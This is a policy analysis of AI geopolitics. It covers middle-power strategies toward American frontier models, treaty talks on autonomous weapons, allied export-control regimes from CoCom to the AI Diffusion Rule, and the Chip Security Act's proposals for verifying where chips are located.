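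A large majority has less influence in forums where every country has a veto, such as the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The Convention's 128 members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for binding rules. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

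*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal for such rules was weakened on the last night of talks. At about two in the morning, the proposal was still for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, states would only "elaborate" an instrument, and the prohibitions had been removed. Government experts will work on a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss chair called this a significant step forward, but either Russia or the United States can still block a treaty at the end.

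The supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold suggests. Canada and Norway did this with the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither. The landmine treaty still reduced production and trade around the world, and the United States largely followed it for years. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty because they did not want to be bound by a ban that Russia had never accepted. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably face the same pressure.

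### Can a country set norms without leading in AI?

The argument that the EU can influence AI development beyond its borders rests on markets. Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because one version of a product is cheaper than two, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the Commission, although Meta refused. More than 180 organisations have signed another code, which covers the labelling of AI-generated content. Switzerland's decision to build its Apertus language model around EU rules suggests that the effect also reaches public researchers outside the EU.

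Governments are also large customers. Brookings argues that they should use their purchasing power in areas such as hospitals, power grids and railways, where it matters which country's law the supplier must obey. Purchasing could also give the A Coruña text some force, since the text asks governments to include testing in their military purchasing. A company that wanted a Dutch or South Korean defence contract would then have to supply test results and records, whether or not its own government had endorsed the text.

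*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that capable countries with smaller markets and ties to both the United States and China, such as South Korea and Singapore, could offer to test and certify both powers' AI models. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, so trust depends on outside testing and certification, and the two powers are unlikely to trust each other's inspectors. The difficulty is getting access to the models. Anthropic did not give even Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

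Sceptics reply that rules cannot replace capability. Brookings favours using market power but calls regulation without independent capability "dependence management". The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from Europe but, as Europeans learned in June 2026, cannot order it to supply one. Developers can also release a product late in Europe or not at all, which is easy with an online service.

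The market argument is convincing for commercial AI but weak for weapons. OpenAI and Google want European customers and will accept a lot of paperwork to keep them. The American, Russian and Chinese armed forces do not sell products in Europe, and they buy mostly from companies in their own countries. Limits on military AI will therefore mainly bind the countries that choose them, unless the great powers decide a particular limit serves their own interests.

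Even in commercial AI, Europe's leverage could shrink as its companies and hospitals come to depend on American models, because a threat to remove a model is believable only if its users have an alternative. Mistral could provide one without matching the best American systems, if its models are good enough for most of the work. The EU has had the power to withdraw a leading model only since August 2026, and its first serious dispute with an American developer will show whether it is willing to use that power.

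## Proposals for middle powers to act together

No allied government could make Washington restore access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, and none had a model of its own that could replace them. Researchers have suggested several ways for middle powers to combine their money, markets and suppliers so that they are harder for a great power to cut off. By December 2026 governments had agreed mainly to cooperate on safety research and testing, which threatens nobody and costs much less than those proposals.

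### Four possible futures

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins, Teddy Tawil and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, argues that the right strategy depends on how fast the best models improve and how far ahead they are of free or inexpensive ones, neither of which anyone can yet predict. The paper calls this lead the "frontier premium". If a free model can do most of what the leading one can, the premium is small and losing access to the leading model does little harm.

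Fast progress and a large gap produce what the study calls Chokepoint World. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy, partly because developers have learned to prevent distillation. American export controls preserve the US lead in chips, so Washington has both a reason and the means to restrict the best models. Allied government agencies might still get access, but the public in those countries would not.

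The study's other scenarios are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. Tiered Access presumably combines a large gap with slow progress. Washington could still decide who uses the best models, but other governments would have time to negotiate terms or build a substitute. Transform or Die fits fast progress and a small gap, where powerful models are cheap for everyone, including criminals, and countries that are slow to reorganise their economies fall behind. Adopt for Advantage would then be the mildest case, where models are cheap, change is slow, and most of the gains go to whoever uses AI best.

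Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Brookings notes that Chinese open-weight models close to the frontier cost very little to obtain, which suggests a small premium. Yet American officials thought Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different enough from other models to keep foreigners from using them. The premium may also vary by task. It could be small for translating documents and large for finding software flaws, in which case a country would face two of these scenarios at once.

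### A joint frontier model

The most expensive proposal is for a group of allied democracies to build their own frontier model. In an interview that Reed summarises, Anton Leicht, a Carnegie researcher, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. Leicht compares the model to a warplane, which a government buys because it needs one, without expecting to recoup the cost. A company with wide autonomy would run the project, hire leading engineers and give them enormous computing power.

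The cost would be $125 billion a year, less than Amazon alone expected to invest in 2026. Together, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea would pay about 0.6% of their combined GDP of roughly $20 trillion. If they split the cost in proportion to GDP, Britain would owe about $25 billion a year, which is more than 35 times its whole £500 million fund for domestic AI companies but well below its defence spending.

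Chips would be harder to obtain than money. The project would need a huge number of Nvidia processors before it had an alternative, and Washington could refuse the export licences. Leicht thinks the United States might also impose tariffs, share less intelligence or block access to American AI coding tools. Under the proposal, members would respond by threatening to withhold their own supplies to the chip industry, including ASML's machines. They would therefore need to be able to bargain together before they could build a joint model.

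### Bargaining with supplies

Winter-Levy and colleagues think leverage at supply-chain chokepoints is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that most threaten middle powers. Countries would have more leverage acting together than alone. The United States might manage for a while without Japanese chip materials, but it could not replace Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory as well. Countries with less to withhold, such as Canada, could contribute money or energy.

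Brookings argues against using these positions to apply pressure, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. It would rather make mutual dependence more visible and better organised, so that both sides have a reason for restraint. The Carnegie researchers also want Washington to be reluctant to cut a country off, and an important supplier can create that reluctance without threatening anybody. The two views differ mainly on what to do if Washington cuts off access anyway.

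Withholding lithography machines would work too slowly at that stage, as it would have in June. Withholding high-bandwidth memory would work faster, since Nvidia cannot finish its processors without it, but South Korea would have to stop selling to some of its best customers. A supplier country could probably gain more by using its position in advance and asking for guaranteed access to models when it negotiates a trade or investment deal.

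Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers (Liu, 2026, *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*). American companies would need much longer to replace ASML's machines than Korean companies needed to replace the chemicals, but a serious threat to withhold them would give Washington a reason to start funding the attempt.

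### Shared computing and government purchasing

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing and testing, while each country kept control of how it used the results. They would concentrate on AI for factories and critical services, and keep using American and Chinese models where these were cheap and safe enough.

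Brookings estimates that this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national programmes can supply only tens of billions. It expects government purchasing to make up part of the difference. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. If they spent 1% of that on the group's AI products, the companies would receive €20 billion a year, twice the total public money on offer for Europe's gigafactories.

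For coordinated purchasing to work, governments would have to commit a fixed share of their purchases in advance and let one another's companies compete for the contracts. Companies can borrow against signed contracts, but not against political announcements. Purchasing also avoids the unanimous vote that new EU borrowing would probably need. International trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, though they include exceptions for security.

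European governments have organised such projects well, as with Airbus, and badly, as with Gaia-X, a plan for a European cloud. Airbus was a company with its own balance sheet and launch customers. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no one responsible for a product, and it never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies. Brookings wants AI to follow the Airbus model. Airbus is also a warning, because the United States challenged its subsidies at the World Trade Organization in 2004 and eventually put tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods.

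Liu, of Cambridge University's Bennett School, prefers smaller groups in which each country supplies a different part of one product. Liu's example is photonics, which uses light to move data between chips. France's Soitec makes the base material, Israel's Tower Semiconductor makes wafers, and Sweden's Sivers and the American company Lumentum make lasers. Such a group is easier to form because few governments have to agree, and no member can easily take it over. But it would not protect members from a cutoff of AI models, and including an American company would keep the group partly under American control.

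### Using other countries' models

The cheapest strategy is to stop trying to build frontier models and get very good at using them. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, similarly urges Britain and Canada to work together on deploying AI, because neither has the scale of the great powers.

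This is good advice as long as someone will sell the models. The order to Anthropic came four months after Leicht and Ball published their paper in February 2026. A hospital that has rebuilt its work around an American model has gained more from AI than one that has not, but also has more to lose from such an order. The hospital can reduce this risk by writing software that works with several models and keeping an open-weight one ready. How well that protects it depends on the frontier premium.

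Leicht has argued both for importing frontier AI and for a joint effort to build it. The two positions are consistent if the joint model is insurance, which a country might want even while it buys most of its AI from American companies.

### An agreement to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI instead want middle powers to stop anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Their argument starts from the forecast in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that once AI does most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, so its lead will keep growing until nobody can resist it.

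Middle powers would then depend on one superpower winning without starting a major war, keeping control of its own AI and afterwards choosing to respect weaker countries, none of which they could control. If any of these conditions failed, a middle power could lose its independence or its population, even if it had adopted AI well.

Researchers have proposed a binding agreement that a group of middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would ban superintelligence research at home, restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and limit imports of those countries' AI services. These restrictions would give outsiders an economic reason to join, and the group would become more powerful as it grew. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, members would impose broad sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would treat the attempt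 as an imminent threat and allow members to act together in self-defence.

The strongest objection is that the agreement would be weakest when its members needed it most. The first countries to join would be restricting trade with the United States before the group was large enough to deter retaliation. Export restrictions would also not shut down existing American data centres, so a developer close to superintelligence might be able to build it with the chips it already had. A threat of force would be even less convincing, because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and the United States protects many of the likely members.

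Supporters can reply that even a small chance of success is worth a great deal if the alternative is extinction or permanent subordination. That is reasonable if one shares their forecast, but most governments do not act as if they do. Washington might also doubt the members' motives. Leicht points out in *The Awareness Gap* that countries badly placed for an AI-driven economy could have an interest in slowing AI down whether or not it is dangerous.

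### Britain in the four scenarios

These strategies depend heavily on future developments, as Britain's position shows. Its AI Security Institute is among the most experienced government testers of AI models, and the Cambridge company Arm designs processors that Nvidia uses in its AI servers. But Google owns DeepMind, Britain's leading AI laboratory, and Japan's SoftBank controls Arm. Industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in the United States, and 80% of Britain's working data-centre capacity is in London, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

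| | Chokepoint World | Tiered Access | Transform or Die | Adopt for Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow |
| Frontier premium | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Share in a joint frontier model | Very valuable, but may come too late | Valuable and more achievable | Little use | Little use |
| Leverage over suppliers of AI | Essential | Improves Britain's terms | Helps secure chips | Helps secure chips |
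| Faster adoption | Works only while access lasts | Works on the terms Britain obtains | Essential | Main source of gains |
| Cheaper power and more data centres | Useful if Britain still gets chips | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Expertise in testing models | A reason to give Britain access | A reason to give Britain access | Helps find dangerous free models | Helps buyers choose |

Britain would benefit from cheaper power, skilled users and testing in all four scenarios, though by different amounts. It already needs cheaper power and skilled users for ordinary economic reasons, so it would lose little by pursuing them if its predictions about AI were wrong. A joint model would be worthwhile in only two scenarios. In the one where Britain needed it most, the partners would be trying to match rapidly improving models using chips that Washington could withhold.

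Leverage is also useful in every case, but Britain has little of it. Britain's testing expertise did not stop Anthropic from releasing Mythos 5.1 without involving the AI Security Institute. British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes that the government's AI taskforce focus on building enough leverage to guarantee long-term access to advanced AI by the end of the current parliament. The target is sensible, but Britain has no obvious equivalent of ASML. It would probably have to combine several smaller strengths, or help pay for a partner's larger one.

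### What governments have done

Canada and Germany have gone furthest in working together on AI. In February 2026 they signed a declaration on AI and launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology (Werner (2026), *Canada and Germany Sign AI Cooperation Pact, Launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). The Canadian developer Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a partnership in April, then signed a merger agreement in September that still needed regulators' approval (Potter (2026), *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

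The two governments then promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, as LawZero (2026) announced. In October Canada said it would buy a stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). Together the two commitments are worth at most about US$1.4 billion, or 0.3% of Leicht's estimate for a joint frontier model. Nvidia is among the private companies investing alongside Canada, so a developer that Canada is backing to provide sovereign AI will be partly owned by an American chipmaker.

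Britain has concentrated on security. In April its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany, Canada and other middle powers, but that nobody should see this as weakening its relationship with the United States (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). In October Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI safety institutes. They will share information on the risks of frontier models and work on common standards, but are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

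On 21 September, leaders of more than 20 countries jointly urged binding safety measures for advanced AI (AFP's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). They want mandatory testing, shared reporting of incidents and possibly a UN-backed body to oversee frontier models (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). Neither the United States nor China joined them (The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026).

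A declaration in Paris on 9 November involved fewer governments but also included companies. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and seven other AI companies. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public collection of test results in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Google were not among the first signatories.

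Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the centre of its presidency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help them. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, sees the presidency as a chance to agree on guardrails against losing control of AI, but thinks Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Both are G20 members, so they will take part in the talks, and either could block an agreement.

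### What holds cooperation back

Some of the countries most worried about losing access to AI have little to withhold in response. Canada and Britain want reliable access to American models, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control more of what American chip companies need. The Dutch government, for example, might see little reason to risk ASML's business to restore a British hospital's software. Japan and South Korea also distrust each other over technology, and European governments compete to host the same data centres.

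Most of these countries also depend on the United States for defence. American troops are stationed in Germany, Japan and South Korea, and Britain's nuclear submarines carry American-made missiles. Washington could therefore respond to a threat over chips by threatening to reduce its military support. Kendall's reassurance suggests that British ministers are aware of this even when discussing something as harmless as testing.

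Free-riding is easier to prevent in some projects than in others. Brookings proposes giving members access to shared computing and contracts in proportion to their contributions, which should work because a data centre's operators can refuse access to a country that has not contributed. But if a Dutch threat persuaded Washington to restore access for everyone, Britain would benefit without losing any sales. The other members could promise in advance to compensate the Netherlands, but even agreeing on who would cover the losses would be difficult. At ASML's 2025 revenue, a three-month halt to all its sales would delay about €8 billion of income.

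Threatening a cutoff could also provoke the restrictions it was meant to prevent. Brookings expects that even a carefully presented coalition might face new conditions on chip licences, stricter terms in cloud contracts, or tariffs. In a draft letter of August 2026, the State Department objected to "duplicative initiatives" without limiting the phrase to Chinese ones, so the objection could also cover an independent group of allies. A coalition would be safer if it stockpiled processors and made its software portable between suppliers before threatening anyone, but this would take years.

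Joint testing and purchasing are less likely to provoke Washington, but they would not have restored access to Fable 5. A more useful first step might be for several governments to keep a good open-weight model running on shared computers, ready for hospitals and other essential services. This would cost far less than a frontier model and would not require threatening the United States. Each time the governments tested the model, they would also learn how much they would lose in a cutoff.

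## Three ways to run export controls with partners

The United States has used three methods to stop other countries' companies from supplying a rival. It can agree on common controls with the other supplier countries, apply American law to foreign companies, or give each country access to American technology on negotiated conditions. Its China policy uses all three. An unpublished understanding with the Netherlands and Japan covers chipmaking tools, the foreign direct product rule covers processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan, and separate deals cover data centres in the Gulf.

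### CoCom, the Cold War committee

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, began work in Paris in 1950. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom had no treaty. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods to keep from communist countries, and each wrote the lists into its own law. A member that wanted to sell one of the most sensitive items had to ask the others for an exception, and any of them could refuse.

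CoCom held together because its members feared the same enemy and made most of the world's advanced equipment. They also lost fairly little business by complying, since the Soviet bloc was a small customer. The United States added pressure through the Battle Act of 1951, which let it cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the bloc.

The allies were less united on China. From 1952 they restricted more goods to China than to the Soviet Union, but Britain wanted to trade with China and abandoned the stricter list in 1957, and most other members followed.

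In the best-known leak, Toshiba Machine of Japan shipped computer-controlled milling machines to the Soviet Union between 1982 and 1984, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. Toshiba Machine had fraudulently described the machines to Japanese officials as a simpler model. American officials believed that the machines helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom had no inspectors of its own, so it relied on each member to catch violations by its own companies.

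### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement struggles with China

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started two years later with Russia as a founding member. Wassenaar's 42 members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides which of its own exports to approve, and none can block another's sale. Under its founding text, the arrangement may not target any state or group of states.

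Russia can therefore hold up a new entry on the list, and even an agreed entry does not oblige the Dutch government to refuse a Chinese order. Wassenaar is also meant to prevent destabilising build-ups of weapons, a narrower purpose than that of the American controls, which are meant to slow an industry that mostly serves civilians.

In 2024 the United States and several allies bypassed Wassenaar by adopting similar national controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking technology. Washington let companies send these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent rules, so allies that joined could trade more easily. CSIS reports that BIS has more recently restricted travel to Wassenaar and reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments, which will make such arrangements harder to negotiate.

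### A smaller group of chip suppliers

In "COCOM's daughter?" (2022), Kevin Wolf, a former head of American export controls, and the researcher Emily Weinstein proposed a new export control body. They argued that existing regimes were designed to stop the spread of weapons, and that countries with key technologies need a forum for wider strategic concerns.

For chipmaking tools, such a group could start with only the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Germany would be useful because Zeiss makes the mirrors and lenses in ASML's machines. South Korea and Taiwan would have to join before the group could control memory and advanced processors. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan, so an informal committee like CoCom would work better than a treaty.

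The harder problem is lost trade. CoCom's members gave up little, but China still buys about a fifth of what ASML sells. In April 2026, according to CSIS, China combined its export controls, anti-sanctions rules and other powers in a single set of supply-chain regulations. A useful agreement would have to specify what members will do when China retaliates against one of them, which the 2023 understanding apparently did not. They could, for example, share stocks of rare earths or promise not to take the sales that another member gives up.

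Chatham House proposes that partners go beyond hardware controls and also coordinate limits on large-scale computing, checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud, and restrictions on what users can ask those models to do. If each country wrote these rules alone, users could move to the country with the weakest ones.

### When a control only moves sales

The United States can avoid these negotiations by acting alone, but this works only if nobody else can take over the blocked sales. The basic sum is simple:

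fall in China's supply = sales blocked − extra sales by other suppliers

In this example, which uses invented figures, Chinese factories buy 100 etching tools a year at $5 million each: 60 from an American company, 30 from a Japanese one and 10 from Chinese ones. The United States then blocks the American company's sales.

| | US acts alone; tool easy to replace | US acts alone; tool hard to replace | US and Japan both act; tool easy to replace |
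|---|---|---|---|
| Sales blocked | 60 | 60 | 90 |
| Extra Japanese sales | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| Extra Chinese sales | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Tools China still gets | 95 | 50 | 30 |
| Fall in supply | 5% | 50% | 70% |

In the first case, the American company loses $300 million a year and China loses almost nothing. The Japanese company gains $200 million, some of which it can spend on research to become a stronger competitor. In the second case, the same ban halves China's supply because other companies lack the skill or spare capacity to replace the tool. The third case shows the added effect of Japanese cooperation when the tool is easy to replace.

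Joint controls on an ordinary tool might hold China back for only a few years. If Chinese toolmakers in the third case raised their output by half each year, they would go from 30 tools to 101 in three years and replace everything China had lost. The delay would be longer for lithography machines, which Chinese companies have found much harder to copy.

Sales since 2022 do not show clearly how far Japanese and Dutch companies replaced American suppliers in China. In October 2025 the US House Select Committee on China found that Chinese buyers had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, about two-thirds more than in 2022. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research also became more dependent on China in that period, as factories outside the controls stocked up. American sales to China should have fallen if Japanese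 and Dutch companies had simply taken them over. Such replacement probably happened at restricted factories, but the larger weakness of the controls was that so many other factories could still buy equipment.

### American law abroad and the removal of American parts

Washington can block backfill by applying its own law to foreign suppliers. It tried this in June 1982, when Ronald Reagan's administration barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Europe. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed companies that honoured their contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

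The chip rules have lasted longer, partly because ASML and TSMC could not easily replace the American light sources and tools they depend on.

A company with simpler needs could redesign its product. Suppose the Japanese toolmaker in the example uses American parts, and Washington threatens to block all 70 of the tools it now hopes to sell to China each year. At a 30% margin, those sales would earn $105 million a year in profit. If replacing the American parts cost $200 million, the redesign would pay for itself in about two years. The company would probably go ahead if it expected the restrictions to last longer than that and believed the new design would escape them.

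European satellite makers did something similar after the United States put commercial satellites under its weapons-export rules in 1999. Thales Alenia Space marketed a satellite as free of American parts subject to those rules and sold some to China, which launched them on its own rockets. Thales dropped the product after American investigators found that some of its components came from the United States.

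Chips make US controls harder to escape, because the foreign direct product rule can cover a machine based on the chips inside it. But each time the United States extends its jurisdiction, it gives allies and China another reason to fund alternatives, so its power to control exports will probably weaken over time. That power is strongest where a replacement would take a decade to develop, as with lithography.

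### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

The third approach regulates access to American products. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, divided the world into three groups.

| | Countries | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | Almost unrestricted |
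| Tier 2 | Most of the world, including Singapore, India, Israel, Poland and the UAE | National caps, with exceptions |
| Tier 3 | China, Russia and others under arms embargoes | Effectively barred |

The standard cap for a Tier 2 country was 790 million units of total processing performance from 2025 to 2027. One Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

A country that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its cap. Orders of up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap.

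Large cloud companies from Tier 1 countries could apply for approval to build outside the caps. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing in Tier 1 countries and no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Trusted companies from Tier 2 countries could apply for separate allowances of up to about 320,000 chips by the end of 2027. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models.

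This system let governments know their limits in advance and gave them a defined reward for reaching a security agreement. It also made it harder for smugglers to move from one lightly controlled country to the next, because the rule covered almost every destination.

But the rule offended many partners. It put ten EU members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2, which split the single market. Poland and Israel, both close American partners, faced caps, while Ireland did not. Nvidia and other American companies warned that the rule would send customers to Chinese suppliers.

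On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, most of whose requirements were due to take effect two days later. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration also wanted to use access to chips as leverage in negotiations with individual countries, which fixed caps would have limited.

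### Individual deals and the American AI export programme

Two days later Trump announced the UAE campus, with a plan for up to 500,000 chips a year. The standard Tier 2 cap allowed a tenth of that number over three years, although the UAE could have received more through approved companies. The conditions on the deal, including investment in the United States, reflected the UAE's wealth as well as the security of its data centres, so a poorer country with equally good customs enforcement would have had much less to offer.

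In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications to export to particular countries. The government can support the packages it chooses with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help. Companies still have to follow American export controls.

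The programme gives Washington something to offer countries that might otherwise buy from Huawei, and a hospital or ministry may find a complete system easier to use than a shipment of processors. It also makes buyers more dependent on the United States, because a country that bought its chips, cloud service and models together could lose more if Washington later withdrew permission, as foreign users of Anthropic's models learned in June 2026.

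Country categories have partly returned. The UAE now has favoured status, while exports of advanced chips to Singapore and Malaysia generally need a licence. The new system is less predictable than the Diffusion Rule because a country's access depends more on its latest negotiation with Washington.

### How a chip can show where it is

Deals and licences set conditions before delivery, but officials also need to know where chips go afterwards. BIS has so few resources for tracking complex supply chains that it has been almost impossible to crack down on smuggling, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. One proposed remedy is to check where chips are by having them answer signals from computers at known locations.

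The computer, called a landmark server, sends a chip a random challenge. The chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other device should have. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the answer takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometres away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in China, because a signal would take about 20 milliseconds to reach Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, and return. A smuggler could make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could not make it seem closer, because physics limits how fast the signal can travel.

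The method is less certain near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive the chip's answer within roughly 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a Chinese location. Ordinary network delays could make that impossible. A late or missing answer would only be a reason for inspectors to look for the chip.

The method also depends on the key staying secret and the software staying intact. Even then, it cannot show who is using the chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass the test even if a Chinese company were renting it. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would address this by letting cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

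### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered a detailed version as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to write the final rules. It permits several methods:

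- regular inspections or counts at the buyer's site
- regular statements from an American or other trusted company that every chip is accounted for
- signals to a landmark server
- other methods that give officials high confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The department could require different methods in different regions or from different companies. It could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The amendment does not direct the department to require new hardware, a "kill switch" for disabling chips remotely or a feature that stops them from working outside an approved area. It would exempt chips in the United States and manufacturers that do not design the chips they make, such as TSMC.

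Companies would bear the obligations, but partner governments would have to decide whether American inspectors could visit private sites and whether information about their data centres could leave the country. Huizenga's text directs the department to take data-protection and data-localisation laws into account, and calls for it to recommend easier export rules for countries whose chips carry these protections. The original bill, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), similarly presents verification as a way for more partners to receive larger shipments.

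Supporters think this would spare BIS from choosing between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, says that prototypes already work on H100 chips. Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

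Security is a more serious objection than feasibility. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that tracking features could give attackers a way into American and allied systems. Nvidia similarly argued that a secret backdoor is always a vulnerability (Taipei Times, 2025). A chip can send a signed answer to a location check without giving anyone control of it, but foreign customers would have to trust that the software does nothing else.

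Inspections avoid that problem but are easier to cheat if the company knows when they are coming. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, makes this point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) and notes that the committee's version calls for "periodic" visits, not random ones. Random checks can work without covering many servers. If 5% of a data centre's servers were missing, an inspector who checked 60 picked at random from the company's records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The inspector would have to check the chips' electronic identities, since smugglers have allegedly used dummy servers to fool visitors.

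The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The act is in the negotiated defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December and Congress has not yet passed. The bill also contains the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

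Some checking will spread even if the bill fails. Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can help American officials trace processors (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

### Selling to China while asking allies to stop

American requests that allies restrict business with China are harder to defend when Washington loosens its own export controls. A Dutch minister could reasonably ask why ASML should stop repairing machines in China while Nvidia has American permission to sell AI chips there.

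A government could have a coherent reason to sell older AI chips but refuse to sell the equipment to make new ones. An AI chip becomes outdated in a few years and keeps its buyer using American software, while a lithography machine can produce Chinese chips for well over a decade. This would explain the policy but would not make it fair to allies, since American companies would collect most of the money and foreign toolmakers would bear much of the cost.

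Bresnick thinks Beijing's rare-earth controls frightened the Trump administration into a truce over technology. If so, Washington is asking the Netherlands and Japan to withstand the kind of pressure that made it ease its own policy. An ally might also fear that the United States will trade away a control after the ally has passed a matching law and suffered Chinese retaliation.

There is little direct evidence that the H200 decision changed allied policy, and the Dutch government might have opposed the MATCH Act anyway. The AI Overwatch Act would reduce the inconsistency without banning the H200 outright. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

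### Comparing the designs

| | Agreement among suppliers | American law applied abroad | Access on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow; each government must negotiate and change its rules | Fast; BIS can issue a rule without allied consent | Fast for one country, slow for many |
| Coverage | Broad if every main supplier joins | Broad where products depend on American technology | Good for AI chips, poor for foreign-made tools |
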